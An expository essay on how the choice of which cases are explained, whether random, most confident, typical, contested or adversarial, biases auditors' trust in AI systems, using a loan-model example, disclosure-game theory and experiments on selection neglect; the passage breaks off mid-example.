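# How the Choice of Which Cases to Explain Shapes Overseers' Trust in AI Systems

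## Judging an AI system from a few explained cases

Overseers usually judge an AI system from a few explained cases, and the choice of cases affects their judgment. An overseer is anyone who has to decide how far to rely on the system, such as an auditor, a user, a safety evaluator or a regulator. A case is one input and what the system did with it. An explanation is an account of why the system did that, and can come from a separate method or from the system itself.

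An auditor reviewing a bank model that decides two million loan applications a year might have time to study only fifteen of them properly. *Caution to the Exemplars*, by Leemann, Rong and colleagues, gives time constraints as the reason auditors usually see explanations for only a limited number of examples. *Why Should I Trust You?*, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), formalizes this limit as a budget B, the number of explanations a person is willing to look at, and sets B to six in one of its studies. Bank examiners have more time, but they also read only a sample. The *Fair Lending* appendix for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, has them read between 75 and 150 refusals of applicants from a legally protected group when a lender has issued more than 150 such refusals.

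Ribeiro and colleagues argue that explaining single cases can reveal problems that an accuracy figure misses, even though the figure can cover far more decisions. The figure comes from test data, which may share a flaw with the training data. The researchers cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the answer the model had to predict. A model that relied on the ID number would score well in testing and fail in a hospital. An explanation that listed "patient ID" near the top would reveal the problem, which would be hard to detect from the predictions alone.

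### Kinds of explanation

A *feature attribution* gives each part of the input a weight for how far and in which direction it pushed the output. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the attribution lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Their method, LIME, makes many copies of the input with pieces removed, records the model's output for each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. Copies closer to the original have more influence on the fit.

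A *counterfactual* describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the model would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more a year. A *similar example* is another case that resembles the one being explained, such as an earlier applicant with nearly the same income and debts whom the model also rejected. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to non-specialists, includes both. One participant in its study wanted similar examples because the system was only 85% accurate.

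Researchers also study how a model's internal components produce its outputs, which is called mechanistic interpretability. They may find a neuron, or a feature extracted with a tool such as a sparse autoencoder, that responds to certain inputs, and give it a *label* such as "mentions of missed payments". Finally, a language model can produce its own *written reasoning*, such as a paragraph stating that it recommended refusal because the applicant missed three payments last year. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-explanation.

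Most of these explanations are local, meaning that each concerns a single output. A label for an internal feature, however, amounts to a claim about all the inputs that activate the feature, although the person who wrote it may have looked at only a few dozen.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is the overseer's attitude toward a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system that justifies that attitude. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, insist on this distinction because much of the literature uses the words interchangeably, and because people can trust an untrustworthy model or distrust a trustworthy one. Reliance is what the overseer does, such as accepting or overriding an output. An auditor might rate her trust in the loan model at seven out of ten and still overrule half of its refusals. Spillner,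 Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by counting accepted recommendations.

According to Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, trust guides people's reliance on a machine when its complexity makes a complete understanding impractical. An auditor who has fifteen explained cases out of two million is in this position.

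Calibrated trust matches how well the system performs, both overall and case by case. An overseer's trust can be accurate overall but not case by case. Suppose a system is right in 90 cases out of 100. An overseer who believes exactly that, and so accepts every output, has an accurate overall opinion but accepts all ten errors. Another who overrides ten outputs at random catches one error on average and rejects nine correct answers. Trust is calibrated case by case only when the overseer can tell the ten wrong outputs from the rest. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) therefore treats calibrating trust as a different goal from raising it. Displaying a high accuracy score may make people accept more outputs without helping them see which ones to reject. Accepting wrong outputs is usually called overreliance, and rejecting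 right ones is called underreliance. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) points out that people may blindly accept or completely reject even a perfectly safe system if nobody understands it.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) adds to its definition of warranted trust the condition that the system's trustworthiness must have caused the trust. Trust based on chosen cases can fail this condition even when it is accurate. Suppose a vendor shows an auditor ten good decisions, and she correctly concludes that the model is right 95% of the time. If the vendor could have found ten equally good decisions from a model that is right 70% of the time, she would have said 95% about that model too, so her estimate is correct by luck. The typical experimental test, as *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes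 it, follows the same causal idea. Researchers vary how trustworthy a system is and measure how much people rely on it.

An overseer's trust could be expected to match either the system's overall accuracy or its performance on the particular cases she saw. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) compares people's judgments of a skin-lesion classifier with both measures. The two should be close when the cases are a fair sample, but if the sample is skewed, an overseer can judge the cases she saw perfectly and still be badly wrong about the system.

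### Correct outputs and faithful explanations

Afroogh and colleagues define accuracy as how often a model's predictions are correct, regardless of how the model arrives at them, and faithfulness as how closely an explanation represents what the model computes. An explanation may be faithful or unfaithful whether it sounds sensible or absurd.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on messages outside its training data. LIME showed that it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The explanation was useful here because it exposed a bad reason behind outputs that were mostly right.

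The opposite case is more awkward for an overseer. A loan model might refuse an applicant because of her postcode while the explanation cites her debts, and the refusal might even be correct. US rules forbid lenders to give applicants such an inaccurate explanation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) states in its commentary that the reasons a lender discloses must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. Experimenters can also vary a model's accuracy and its explanations' fidelity separately. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) pairs classifiers of very different accuracy with high-fidelity explanations, random explanations, or none.

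A flattering sample is a set of cases that makes the system, its explanations, or both look better than they are across all cases. Fifteen correct decisions hide how often the system errs, even if the explanations are accurate, and a sample can also hide the explanation method's failures by including only cases where it happens to work. LIME, for example, fits a simple weighted sum around each case, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful explanation of that form if the model is highly non-linear close to the case. Someone who leaves out such cases will make the method look more reliable than it is, perhaps unintentionally.

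### Three choices before the overseer looks

A person or a piece of software decides which part of the system to explain. The bank's "model" might consist of a credit score, a fraud filter and a language model that reads applicants' letters, and an auditor who receives explanations of only the credit score learns nothing about the other two. The FDIC tells its examiners to ask how many scoring models a lender applies to each product and how those models relate to one another. The choice is far wider with a large language model, because a researcher can pick one internal feature out of thousands or millions.

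A selection rule is whatever decides which cases the overseer sees explained, whether or not anyone has written it down. Examples include taking a random 10% of last month's loans and scrolling through the log until a case looks clear enough to put on a slide.

The last choice is which of several possible explanations of the same case to give. A refused applicant may have fallen short on seven factors, but according to the CFPB a list of more than four reasons is not likely to be helpful, so the lender has to leave some out. FDIC examiners check how the lender selects the reasons it discloses. Counterfactuals raise the same difficulty. It might be true both that the applicant would have been approved with $5,000 more income and that they would have been approved with one fewer credit card, and these explanations leave rather different impressions of the model.

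With three components, two million applications and four candidate explanations for each combination, the bank could show the auditor any of 24 million explanations, and the auditor will look at only fifteen.

### Five selection rules

Suppose the loan model scores every application from 0 to 100 and approves those that score 50 or above. The score is the model's estimate of the chance that the application meets the bank's lending standard. Here are eight invented decisions.

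| Application | Score | Decision | What the file contains | Rule that picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | Approve | High salary, long clean credit record, small loan | Most confident |
| B | 91 | Approve | Forged payslip | Adversarially chosen |
| C | 76 | Approve | Income and debts near the average for approved applicants | Typical |
| D | 54 | Approve | Late payments, with an excuse that some loan officers believe | Contested |
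| E | 47 | Refuse | Gap in employment that loan officers read differently | Contested |
| F | 27 | Refuse | Income and debts near the average for refused applicants | Typical |
| G | 12 | Refuse | Meets every written requirement, but the postcode has many past defaults | Adversarially chosen |
| H | 3 | Refuse | Recent bankruptcy, no income | Most confident |

**Most confident.** This rule selects the cases where the model assigns the highest probability to its own answer. A score of 98 means a 98% probability that the application meets the standard, and a score of 3 means a 97% probability that it fails. Vendors and others who demonstrate a system have reason to favour such cases because the decisions look obvious and the explanations tend to be crisp. Zhang and colleagues observe that on uncertain cases no single feature may stand out, which makes the explanation look ambivalent.

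A rule that selects **typical cases** takes those near the centre of their group, here C for the approvals and F for the refusals. Researchers and teachers use typical cases to show a model's ordinary behaviour in a few pictures. Ribeiro and colleagues have a similar method, which picks a small set of cases that covers the most important features while avoiding repetition. They call such a set "representative", but auditors also use that word for random samples, so a reader should check which meaning the writer intends.

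**Random.** Every case has the same chance of selection, so a draw of two from the table could produce any of the 28 pairs, including A and H. Auditors who have to quantify quality use this rule. Fannie Mae buys mortgages from US lenders, and its *Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review Process* (2026) requires each lender to review either a random 10% of each month's loans or a statistically valid random sample, and to calculate its defect rate from the result.

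**Contested cases** are those on which competent people disagree or the system has low confidence. The same files often meet both criteria, as D and E do, but a model can have high confidence about an application on which loan officers disagree. Leemann and colleagues use the first criterion, calling a case ambiguous when human raters disagree about its correct label. Bank examiners seek out what the FDIC manual calls marginal transactions, including approvals that very narrowly met the standard and refusals that depended on whether a break in employment had a credible explanation. They do so because unequal treatment may be more likely among applicants who are neither clearly well qualified nor clearly unqualified (FDIC, 2024).

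**Adversarially chosen.** Someone who is trying to expose a failure picks the case. Safety testers and investigative journalists work this way because one serious failure can settle whether a system is fit for use. An adversarial chooser looks for failures, whether or not anyone disputes them. Nobody who knew about the forged payslip would argue over application B, and a reviewer couldn't detect the problem from the model's score of 91. Fannie Mae also requires something similar, a discretionary sample aimed at loans with a higher potential for error or fraud, including those whose borrowers default early. Lenders must use this sample in addition to the random one, not in place of it.

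In practice, people combine the rules. Ventura and colleagues built sets of fifteen skin-lesion cases. Each set had one confident correct prediction, one confident wrong prediction, and one prediction with particularly low confidence. Three more cases had conflicting cues, such as a decisive score beside a low reliability rating. They drew the other nine at random but required every set to include both correct and incorrect predictions of each type.

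## What chosen cases can tell a careful reasoner

An overseer who knows the selection rule can calculate how far a set of chosen cases should move her estimate of a system. Suppose the bank's loan model has made 1,000 decisions. It was right in 95% of the 200 decisions it made with high confidence, 86% of the 500 with medium confidence, and 60% of the 300 with low confidence. Overall, 190 + 430 + 180 = 800 decisions were correct, or 80%. The auditor knows none of these figures, but she sees ten decisions with their explanations and can tell whether each was correct.

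### The average of a selected sample

Let y be 1 for a good case (here, a correct decision) and 0 for a bad one, and let s be the chance that the selection rule shows a given case. The expected share of good cases among those the auditor sees is

E[y | selected] = E[y] + Cov(s, y) / E[s]

E[y] is the share of good cases in the whole population, which is 0.80 here. E[s] is the average chance of appearing in the sample, which is 0.01 when the auditor sees ten cases out of 1,000. Cov(s, y), the covariance of s and y, is the average of s × y minus the product of their averages. It is positive if good cases are more likely to appear than bad ones, and negative if they are less likely. The formula follows from weighting every case by its chance of appearing, which gives E[sy] / E[s], and replacing E[sy] with E[s]E[y] + Cov(s, y).

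If the bank draws its ten cases at random from the high-confidence group, s is 10/200 = 0.05 for those 200 cases and zero for the rest. The average of s × y is 0.05 × 190/1,000 = 0.0095, so the covariance is 0.0095 − 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.0015. Dividing by 0.01, the average of s, gives 0.15. Adding this to the system's overall accuracy of 0.80 gives 0.95, so the auditor should expect 95% of the decisions in the chosen cases to be correct.

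| How the bank picks ten cases | Chance of appearing (s) | Cov(s, y) | Cov(s, y) / E[s] | Expected share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 0.01 for every case | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| At random from the high-confidence group | 0.05 in the group, 0 elsewhere | 0.0015 | 0.15 | 95% |
| At random from the low-confidence group | 0.033 in the group, 0 elsewhere | −0.002 | −0.20 | 60% |
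| At random from the correct decisions | 0.0125 if correct, 0 if wrong | 0.002 | 0.20 | 100% |

If a bank picks decisions the model was confident about, the sample will make the model look more accurate than it is, even if the bank never checks which decisions were correct, because confident decisions are more often correct. A weaker preference for confident decisions has a smaller effect. If high-confidence cases are three times as likely to be picked as low-confidence ones, and medium-confidence cases twice as likely, the expected share of correct decisions in the sample is about 85%. A non-random rule, such as picking applications that arrived on a Tuesday, does no harm if the model is as accurate on Tuesdays as on other days.

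A larger sample doesn't reduce the bias. Showing 100 high-confidence cases instead of ten multiplies both the covariance and E[s] by ten, so the bias stays at 15 percentage points. The formula also applies to explanations. If y is 1 when an explanation is faithful, a person who prefers crisp explanations will make the method look more faithful than it is, to the extent that crisp explanations are more often faithful than the rest.

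### Ten correct decisions

Suppose all ten decisions are correct. The probability of this is 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, if the bank drew from the high-confidence group, 0.11 if it drew from all 1,000 decisions, and 0.006 if it drew from the low-confidence group. These figures treat the draws as independent, which makes little difference in groups this large.

An auditor who takes the ten for a random sample will overestimate the model's accuracy. Suppose she starts with a uniform prior, considering every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally plausible. After ten successes in ten cases, her estimate is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%, which is 12 points too high. Seeing more high-confidence cases would make her more certain without correcting the error. If the bank showed her 100 such cases and 95 were correct, she would estimate 94% and put the chance that the true figure was 80% or lower at less than one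 in 50,000.

The rule for choosing cases affects how well ten successes distinguish the 80% system from one that is right only half the time. By Bayes' rule, the auditor should multiply her prior odds between the two systems by the ratio of the probabilities that each would produce what she saw. Ten random successes have probability 0.107 under the 80% system and 0.00098 under the 50% system, so they favour the better system by about 110 to 1. But if the bank hand-picked ten successes from all 1,000 decisions, either system could certainly supply them, since the 80% system has 800 correct decisions and the 50% system has 500. The ratio is then 1, and the auditor's odds should not change.

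Between these extremes, the strength of the evidence depends on how many cases the bank could choose from. Suppose it draws some number of cases at random and shows the best ten.

| Cases drawn | Chance of ten correct, 80% system | Chance of ten correct, 50% system | Odds in favour of the 80% system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.001 | 110 to 1 |
| 12 | 0.558 | 0.019 | 29 to 1 |
| 15 | 0.939 | 0.151 | 6 to 1 |
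| 20 | 0.999 | 0.588 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 30 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 1.02 to 1 |

The same cases can support opposite conclusions, depending on how they were chosen. If nine correct decisions and one error were drawn at random, the odds are 27 to 1 in favour of the 80% system. If the bank instead chose the best ten of twenty, it would have included an error only if it had no tenth correct decision to show. The system therefore got only nine of the twenty right, and the odds are about 350 to 1 in favour of the 50% system.

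Hand-picked failures, like hand-picked successes, are weak evidence of overall accuracy. A critic who can search all 1,000 decisions will find ten errors in any system that is at most 99% accurate. Those errors may still reveal a serious fault, but their number is little help in estimating how often the system fails.

An auditor who knows that the bank drew its cases from the high-confidence group learns something about that group, which is useful if she plans to rely on the model only there. She learns much less about the other cases. Even if she knew that the model was right in 95% of the 200 high-confidence cases, it could be right in all or none of the other 800, so its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 19% to 99%. If every case has some chance of being chosen and she knows those chances, she can weight the sample to correct for how it was selected.

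### Silence as bad news

So far the auditor has taken the rule as given. If the bank chooses the rule, she can also ask why it chose to show these cases and not others. Two economists showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, a seller whose buyers ask this question has to reveal everything.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a hypothetical seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that each box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may say as little as he likes but can't lie. If he says that a box holds "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty.

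The argument is called unravelling because it removes the reasons for silence in steps, starting with vendors whose models are most accurate. Suppose a vendor knows its model's accuracy and can prove it, while the auditor considers 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% equally likely. If she took silence to mean the average, 79%, a vendor with 80% or more would do better by publishing. Silence would then mean 60% or 70%, with an average of 65%, so a vendor with 70% would publish too. Only a vendor with 60% gains nothing by publishing, so the auditor can infer its accuracy from its silence, even if she has no experience with vendors.

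In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who has N pieces of data about a product. Whatever the data, the buyer's estimate of the product's quality after his report must be at least as high as it would be if she saw everything, or he would have shown her everything. But averaged over all possible data, both estimates equal the product's expected quality. The two estimates must therefore be equal in every case that has a chance of occurring, so the salesman hides nothing that matters to the purchase. Milgrom must assume that the buyer acts on any relevant report. Otherwise there is another stable outcome, in which she ignores the salesman and he tells her nothing useful.

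Several of the conditions are hard to meet in an audit. One is that claims must be easy to state and check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A vendor's accuracy on an agreed test is more like the diamond's weight, but a claim that its explanations are faithful is closer to the doctor's claim. Where quality is too hard to describe, Grossman argues that a warranty can replace disclosure, as when a lawyer charges $10,000 for winning a case and only $1,000 for losing it. A vendor could agree to pay for every wrong decision. This works only if the parties can later establish which decisions were wrong, and a bank rarely finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

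The overseer must also know what information the vendor has. In Milgrom's model the buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." A vendor that is silent about rural applicants may be hiding a bad result or may never have tested the model on them, and an auditor who can't tell which has no reason to assume the worst. Milgrom suggests modelling this by making N random and unverifiable, but doesn't pursue it. The argument also requires buyers to assume the worst when a seller is silent, and experiments suggest that people often don't.

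For explained cases, the most important condition is that the buyer can take in every observation. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only k of the N observations. In his equilibrium, the salesman shows the k most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the hidden ones are no better than the worst one shown. Milgrom assumes that the observations are independent once quality is fixed, and that a higher observation is always better evidence of quality. An auditor who sees ten of 1,000 decisions and grades them out of 100 could learn a good deal. If her lowest grade is 72, she can infer that none of the other 990 decisions would earn more than 72. But if she can only mark decisions right or wrong, she learns nothing about the rest from ten correct ones, because no decision can be better than correct.

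### When a selected sample helps

An overseer who knows she is seeing the best cases can sometimes learn more from them than from the same number of random ones. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows when this happens. In its model, an evaluator has to choose an action, such as accepting or rejecting a treatment, whose merit depends on an unknown quality. She sees either n random observations or the n highest of a larger number k, and in the second case she knows k and adjusts for it.

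Suppose the auditor's grades are normally distributed around the model's true average, with a standard deviation of ten points. If she estimates that average from one random case, her estimate has the same standard deviation. The best of ten cases will on average be about 15 points above the true average, so if it earns a 90, she should estimate 75. The best of ten also varies less than a random case, with a standard deviation of about six points. After the correction, the best case is therefore roughly as precise as the average of three random ones, though still less informative than all ten.

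The gain from selection depends on the shape of the noise. With exponential noise, which has a sharp lower limit and a long upper tail, the best of ten observations has a standard deviation of about 12 points instead of 10, so selection makes the evidence worse. With Gumbel noise, taking the best of k observations raises the expected value by a constant and leaves the spread unchanged. An evaluator who subtracts that constant learns as much as she would from one unselected observation.

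The general condition uses the reverse hazard rate, f/F, where f is the probability density at a given value and F is the probability of falling below that value. Di Tillio and colleagues divide this rate for a better system by the rate for a worse one. If the ratio rises with the observed value, a larger k always helps the evaluator. If the ratio falls, and the highest possible observation is the same for both systems, a larger k always hurts. A larger k therefore always helps when the noise is normal or logistic, because the ratio rises in both cases.

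With normal noise, the best of k observations reveals quality exactly in the limit as k grows. This result is fragile because it depends on the far end of the upper tail, where an auditor has the least data. Within one family of bell-like distributions that includes the normal and the Laplace, the researchers find that every member with thinner tails than the Laplace gives full information in the limit, even those arbitrarily close to the Laplace, but the Laplace itself does not.

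Small changes to the selection rule can also reverse the conclusion. When noise is normally distributed, the evaluator gains from seeing the best n of k cases but loses from seeing cases drawn at random from those above a fixed threshold. Each of the best ten of 100 cases has to beat 90 others from the same system, so its score reflects that system's quality. Cases drawn from above a threshold of 80 score above 80 whichever system they come from, so their scores reveal less about its quality.

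These results suggest that an examiner might deliberately let the other side choose. In the French *agrégation*, a competitive examination for teachers, candidates draw two subjects at random and pick the one they prefer. Di Tillio and colleagues calculate that, for a pass-or-fail decision with normal noise, an evaluator who reads n random observations would do better to read n − 1 that the candidate has chosen from n + 2. For example, an auditor would do better with the vendor's best nine cases out of twelve than with ten random ones. The researchers also consider two choosers with opposed interests, such as a prosecutor and a defence lawyer who each strike out the same number of jurors until one remains. That juror holds the median opinion, which under normal noise is more informative than a random juror's.

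The theorems don't cover outcomes that are simply right or wrong, but the calculation for the loan model is short. Suppose the auditor wants to accept a system that is right 80% of the time and reject one that is right 50% of the time. If she sees ten random cases and accepts when at least seven are correct, she will wrongly reject the better system 12% of the time and wrongly accept the worse one 17% of the time. If the vendor shows her its best ten of fifteen random cases, and she accepts only when all ten are correct, those figures fall to 6% and 15%. If all ten are correct, she knows that at least ten of the fifteen were correct, so she learns something about cases she never saw. If the vendor chose the best ten of twenty, she would accept the worse system 59% of the time under the same rule.

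*Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017), which uses an earlier model with binary outcomes, also finds that the effect on the evaluator depends on the kind of manipulation. When accepting a treatment is costly enough, the evaluator loses if the researcher picks subjects by how well the treatment works on them or reports results selectively, but gains if the researcher uses subjects' untreated outcomes to decide who gets the treatment.

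### When the overseer doesn't know how much selection there was

An auditor can know that the vendor chose from fifteen cases if she drew the fifteen herself. If the vendor searched its own logs, she has to guess the number of cases, k. With Gumbel noise, an evaluator who knows k exactly does only as well as she would with random cases, so any uncertainty about k leaves her worse off. With normal noise, she can be somewhat unsure of k without ending up worse off. In a 2018 version of *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio and colleagues give an example in which the evaluator sees either a random observation or the better of two, with equal chances, and doesn't know which. She often does better than with an observation she knows to be random, unless she was strongly inclined to accept from the start.

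When the search is hidden, the vendor also has an incentive to search more. The auditor expects this and discounts what she sees, so some of the vendor's effort is wasted, and under Gumbel noise all of it is. Under normal noise the auditor benefits, because the vendor does the extra searching and she reads only the result. If searching takes the vendor little enough effort and reading takes the auditor a lot, she does better by committing to read a single case than by letting the vendor disclose everything. This gives her a reason to prevent the unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom describe.

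An evaluator who doesn't suspect selection has no such protection, although a little selection may not hurt her. Suppose she is undecided beforehand, the noise is symmetric, and she sees the better of two observations but believes it was chosen at random. She accepts more bad options and more good ones, and the effects cancel exactly. If she was inclined to reject, the extra acceptances can even leave her better off. But as k grows, she ends up accepting everything, and her decisions are no better than if she had seen no evidence. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) makes a similar assumption in its model, where the receiver averages whatever the parties disclose and infers nothing from how they chose it. A laboratory test of the 2017 model, also called *Persuasion Bias in Science*, found that participants in the researcher's role manipulated samples much as the theory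 predicts, while those in the evaluator's role departed from it significantly.

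## How people judge from cases someone else chose

An auditor who knows how the bank picked its cases can correct for the choice, but people in experiments often fail to make this kind of correction, even when the experimenter has told them plainly that something is missing. Researchers use the term selection neglect for the error of judging a sample as if it were random when somebody chose it. Most experiments on it concern lawsuits, investments and number games, not AI systems. They are useful because the researchers knew what the hidden evidence contained and could compare people's answers with those of others who had seen all of it.

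### Ignoring what is missing

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave 137 students summaries of six legal cases. Some students, called jurors, read both sides' arguments and voted for one side. The rest read either the background facts alone or the background facts and one side's arguments. Everyone then predicted how many of 20 jurors had favoured the plaintiff.

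The researchers tried to make it easy for people who read only one side's arguments to allow for the other side's. They reminded these readers at every case that the jurors knew more than they did, and they added no facts to the arguments that weren't in the background. In one case, police arrested a union representative in a drugstore after he refused to stop talking to employees on the shop floor, and he sued for false arrest. Someone who read only his arguments could easily guess that the store would cite the union contract, because the background mentioned it.

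Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, and those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. Students who read both predicted 11.3. When 203 other students watched actors deliver longer arguments on video, the gap between the one-sided groups was about five votes, up from 2.8.

One-sided readers were also slightly more confident. Each student gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes, and the average range was 10.4 votes wide for one-sided readers and 11.1 for those who read both sides. The extra confidence was unjustified, since one-sided readers' predictions were at best as accurate as those of students who read both sides. Brenner and colleagues suggest that confidence depends mainly on how well the available information fits together. If so, an auditor might feel surer after seeing fifteen correct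 decisions with tidy explanations than after seeing fifteen mixed decisions that she could learn more from.

The bias was largest where both sides had strong, evenly matched arguments. Across the six cases, it correlated at −0.75 with the difference in persuasiveness between the sides. That is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because a missing argument matters most when it could have changed the outcome.

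Experience with a subject doesn't necessarily help people account for how cases were selected. Koehler and Mercer (2009), in *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, first showed that fund companies advertise their better performers. The median performance rank of advertised funds lay between the 79th and 100th percentile. They then ran an experiment in which both novice investors and financial professionals responded to advertised returns as if nobody had selected them. A company with many funds will nearly always have a strong performer to advertise. If it runs 40 funds whose results are independent and depend only on luck, there is an 87% chance that at least one will land in the top 5% of the market.

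### How far people fall short

A number game has a correct answer, so it allows a more exact measurement. In Enke (2020), *What You See Is All There Is*, a computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding some from the other side if there were fewer than three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

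In one round, participants saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Anyone who had guessed "above" could infer that the two hidden numbers were below 100, and numbers below 100 average 70. The best estimate was therefore (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70)/6 = 110. The median answer was 120, halfway between the correct estimate and the average of the visible numbers. A control group saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each hidden one, and its median answer was 110.

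Enke scores each answer from 0, for the correct estimate, to 1, for the plain average of the visible numbers. The mean score was 0.49 among the 74 people who faced selected numbers. Only about half of the participants followed a consistent method, but 87% of these were at one extreme or the other, either correcting fully for the selection or not correcting at all. Two auditors shown the same flattering sample might therefore form very different opinions, and the average of those opinions would not represent either auditor's view.

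The error cost money, too. Expected earnings from the eight estimates were €6.33 with selected numbers and €10.32 in the control group.

Sometimes the missing evidence is a single fact that someone chose not to disclose. In theory, people have no reason to withhold information if others assume the worst about silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a game where a sender with private information could reveal it to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed good information and withheld bad information, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what was left out. On average, senders correctly predicted how receivers would act, and those who withheld more did so in line with their predictions.

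The result explains how unravelling can stop partway. Suppose the auditor facing the five vendors with accuracies from 60% to 95% assumes that a silent vendor is 75% accurate. Only the vendors at 60% and 70% will then stay silent, and she will overestimate them by ten points on average. To notice her mistake, she would have to learn the true accuracy of several silent vendors.

### What brings the missing cases to mind

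People might fail to account for how cases were selected because they can't work out how to correct for it, or because they never think of the cases they weren't shown. The evidence mostly supports the second explanation.

Enke asked participants what ten numbers would average if all were above 100, and then if all were below. Almost 80% answered correctly, so most knew enough to make the correction. He also ran a version without selection, in which people estimated the average of eight numbers after seeing four that the computer had picked at random. Their estimates should have been halfway between the average of those four and 100. Many people again reported the average of what they saw, and they neglected the unseen numbers to a degree statistically indistinguishable from that in the original game. An auditor with the same habit would read too much into fifteen cases even if the bank had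 drawn them fairly.

When Enke added a one-line hint telling participants to pay attention also to the numbers they had not seen, the mean neglect score fell from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10. Brenner and colleagues had obtained a similar improvement with a question. Before predicting the vote, half of a group of 149 students rated whether the unseen side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than those they had read. Plaintiff-only and defendant-only predictions differed by 2.7 votes among these students and by 7.1 among the rest. On average, the students who were asked rated the missing side as only slightly weaker, which suggests that the others had mostly failed to consider it rather than dismissed it.

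Koehler and Mercer reach the same conclusion about investors. They think investors understand how selection works but overlook the set the data came from. The error disappeared when an advertisement made the selection transparent. When the company was large and well known, a simple cue about the underlying set of funds was enough, although people's skill in statistical reasoning also made a difference. The equivalent for an AI system would be to state beside the examples how many cases they came from, such as "ten decisions chosen from 1,000".

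Mental effort has the opposite effect. Enke compared a game in which every number was 70 or 130 with a version that replaced the 130s with various numbers between 104 and 150. He analysed only rounds in which any hidden number had to be a 70, so the correction was equally easy in both versions. People still neglected the hidden numbers more when the visible ones were harder to average, by roughly a quarter of the distance between a correct estimate and complete neglect. They also spent longer on the harder problems, so laziness is an unlikely cause. An overseer working through a dense feature attribution may likewise have little attention left for the cases she hasn't seen, though averaging numbers is a rather different task from reading explanations.

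The evidence on feedback is mixed. Enke had one group complete six practice estimates and showed them the true average and their earnings after each pair, but their neglect didn't fall. Jin and colleagues, in contrast, report that people are insufficiently sceptical specifically when they don't get repeated feedback. The results may differ because the feedback in Enke's number game was noisy. In one round the best possible estimate was 103 and the true average was 97, so even someone who reasoned perfectly would have been told they were wrong. Feedback is clearer for a receiver who repeatedly finds that undisclosed information was bad news. Auditors seldom get either kind of feedback, because they rarely find out what was in the files the bank left out.

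Reminding people of hidden cases also has limits. In the number game, almost the only difficulty was thinking of a hidden number, since anyone who did could then substitute 70 for it. But an auditor who remembers the other 990 loan decisions still doesn't know how many were wrong.

### Learning from a teacher's examples

In other settings, people do think hard about why someone showed them a particular case. A teacher who wants to convey "even numbers" should choose 2, 38 and 94 over 2, 4 and 8, because the second set also fits "powers of two". A pupil who expects the teacher to choose this way can infer from 2, 4 and 8 that she doesn't mean all even numbers, even though the numbers alone don't rule that out.

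Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) turn this reasoning into a model in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*. Writing h for the idea to be taught and d for the examples, the model has two parts:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

The teacher favours examples that would lead the learner to believe the right idea, and α sets how strongly. When α is zero, the teacher ignores the learner, and as α grows, the teacher's choice narrows to the best examples. The learner starts with a prior belief, P(h), and updates it by considering how likely a teacher of each idea would have been to choose these examples. The teacher's choices and the learner's beliefs depend on each other, so the calculation alternates between them until they are consistent.

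Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the loan model refuses everyone who has ever missed a payment (the strict rule) or only those who missed one in the past year (the lenient rule). She considers the two rules equally likely. Under the strict rule, half of the refused applicants missed their payment in the past year and half missed it earlier. A bank employee shows her the case of one refused applicant, who missed a payment last month.

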